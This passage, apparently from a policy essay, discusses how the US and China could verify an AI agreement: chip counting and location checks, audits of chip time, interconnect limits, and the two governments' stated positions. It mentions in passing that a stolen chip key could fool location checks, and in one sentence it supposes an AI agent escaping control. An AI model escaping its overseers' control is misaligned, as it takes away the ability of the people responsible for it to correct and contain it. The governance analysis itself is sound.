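Chips are the easiest to check. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also follow new ones from the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres. Later, chips could report their own locations. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. The signal has to travel there and back, and it can't go faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be more than 1,500 kilometres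 away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.

It is harder to prove that known chips aren't training a large model. A data centre could record what its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work to check the records. They would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan, would take one chip about 29 million days. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so inspectors would have to account for only about a fifth of that time to rule out such a run. If ten such centres could work together on one model, inspectors would have to account for 92% of their combined time. Inspectors would also need a computer that both countries trusted to repeat the work without leaking it.

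Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between chips is promising. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely with one another but send and receive very little from outside the group. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently help train a large model across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

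It is much harder to check how a country uses its AI. Inspectors would have to find and watch every copy of a model. They could test a model for dangerous abilities, but they would have to be sure it was the one in use, and researchers don't yet know how to test for many of the properties that matter. Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that no instrument would, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well, though an employee who exposed a secret military programme would take an enormous risk. Inspections also can't show what a future president will want.

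Only a few of the methods, mainly physical inspections, are ready, and most of the others need years of research. The methods closest to being ready count chips and limit training, so they suit an agreement not to build superintelligence much better than a promise not to exploit it. An American government that sincerely wanted to reassure China might therefore find it easier to accept a limit on its power than to prove how it would use that power.

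### What Washington and Beijing accept

Neither government seems close to allowing inspections. According to the London think tank Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

Public statements from China and the United States suggest that both would resist outside control of their AI. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to the United Nations calling for "equal AI sovereignty" (Tao and Sun, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, 2026). It also wants an equal part in setting AI standards (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). A government that wants to help write the rules may still not want foreigners in its data centres. China would probably also suspect inspectors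 who counted its chips of helping Washington enforce US export controls. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to have a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The Straits Times' report of his speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), mentions no inspections. The warning channel wasn't operating yet in mid-November, according to VOA's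 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The channel could be useful because a quick explanation of an escaped AI agent might prevent the mistaken retaliation that critics of deterrence by sabotage fear.

Bessent also announced that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer: Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).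 Even an inspector with full access would struggle to judge compliance, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is in a sense involved in the decision.

Still, both leaders have a selfish reason to keep this promise, because neither wants a computer to start a war for him. The United States would have to give up far more to keep a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage, so China would need much better evidence of compliance.

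Chinese and Western scholars have begun to study how to provide such evidence. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss checks based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both trust. Neither country is likely to let the other install a monitoring device it hasn't examined itself. This research would have to begin years before a treaty, while relations were still too poor for the two countries to sign one.
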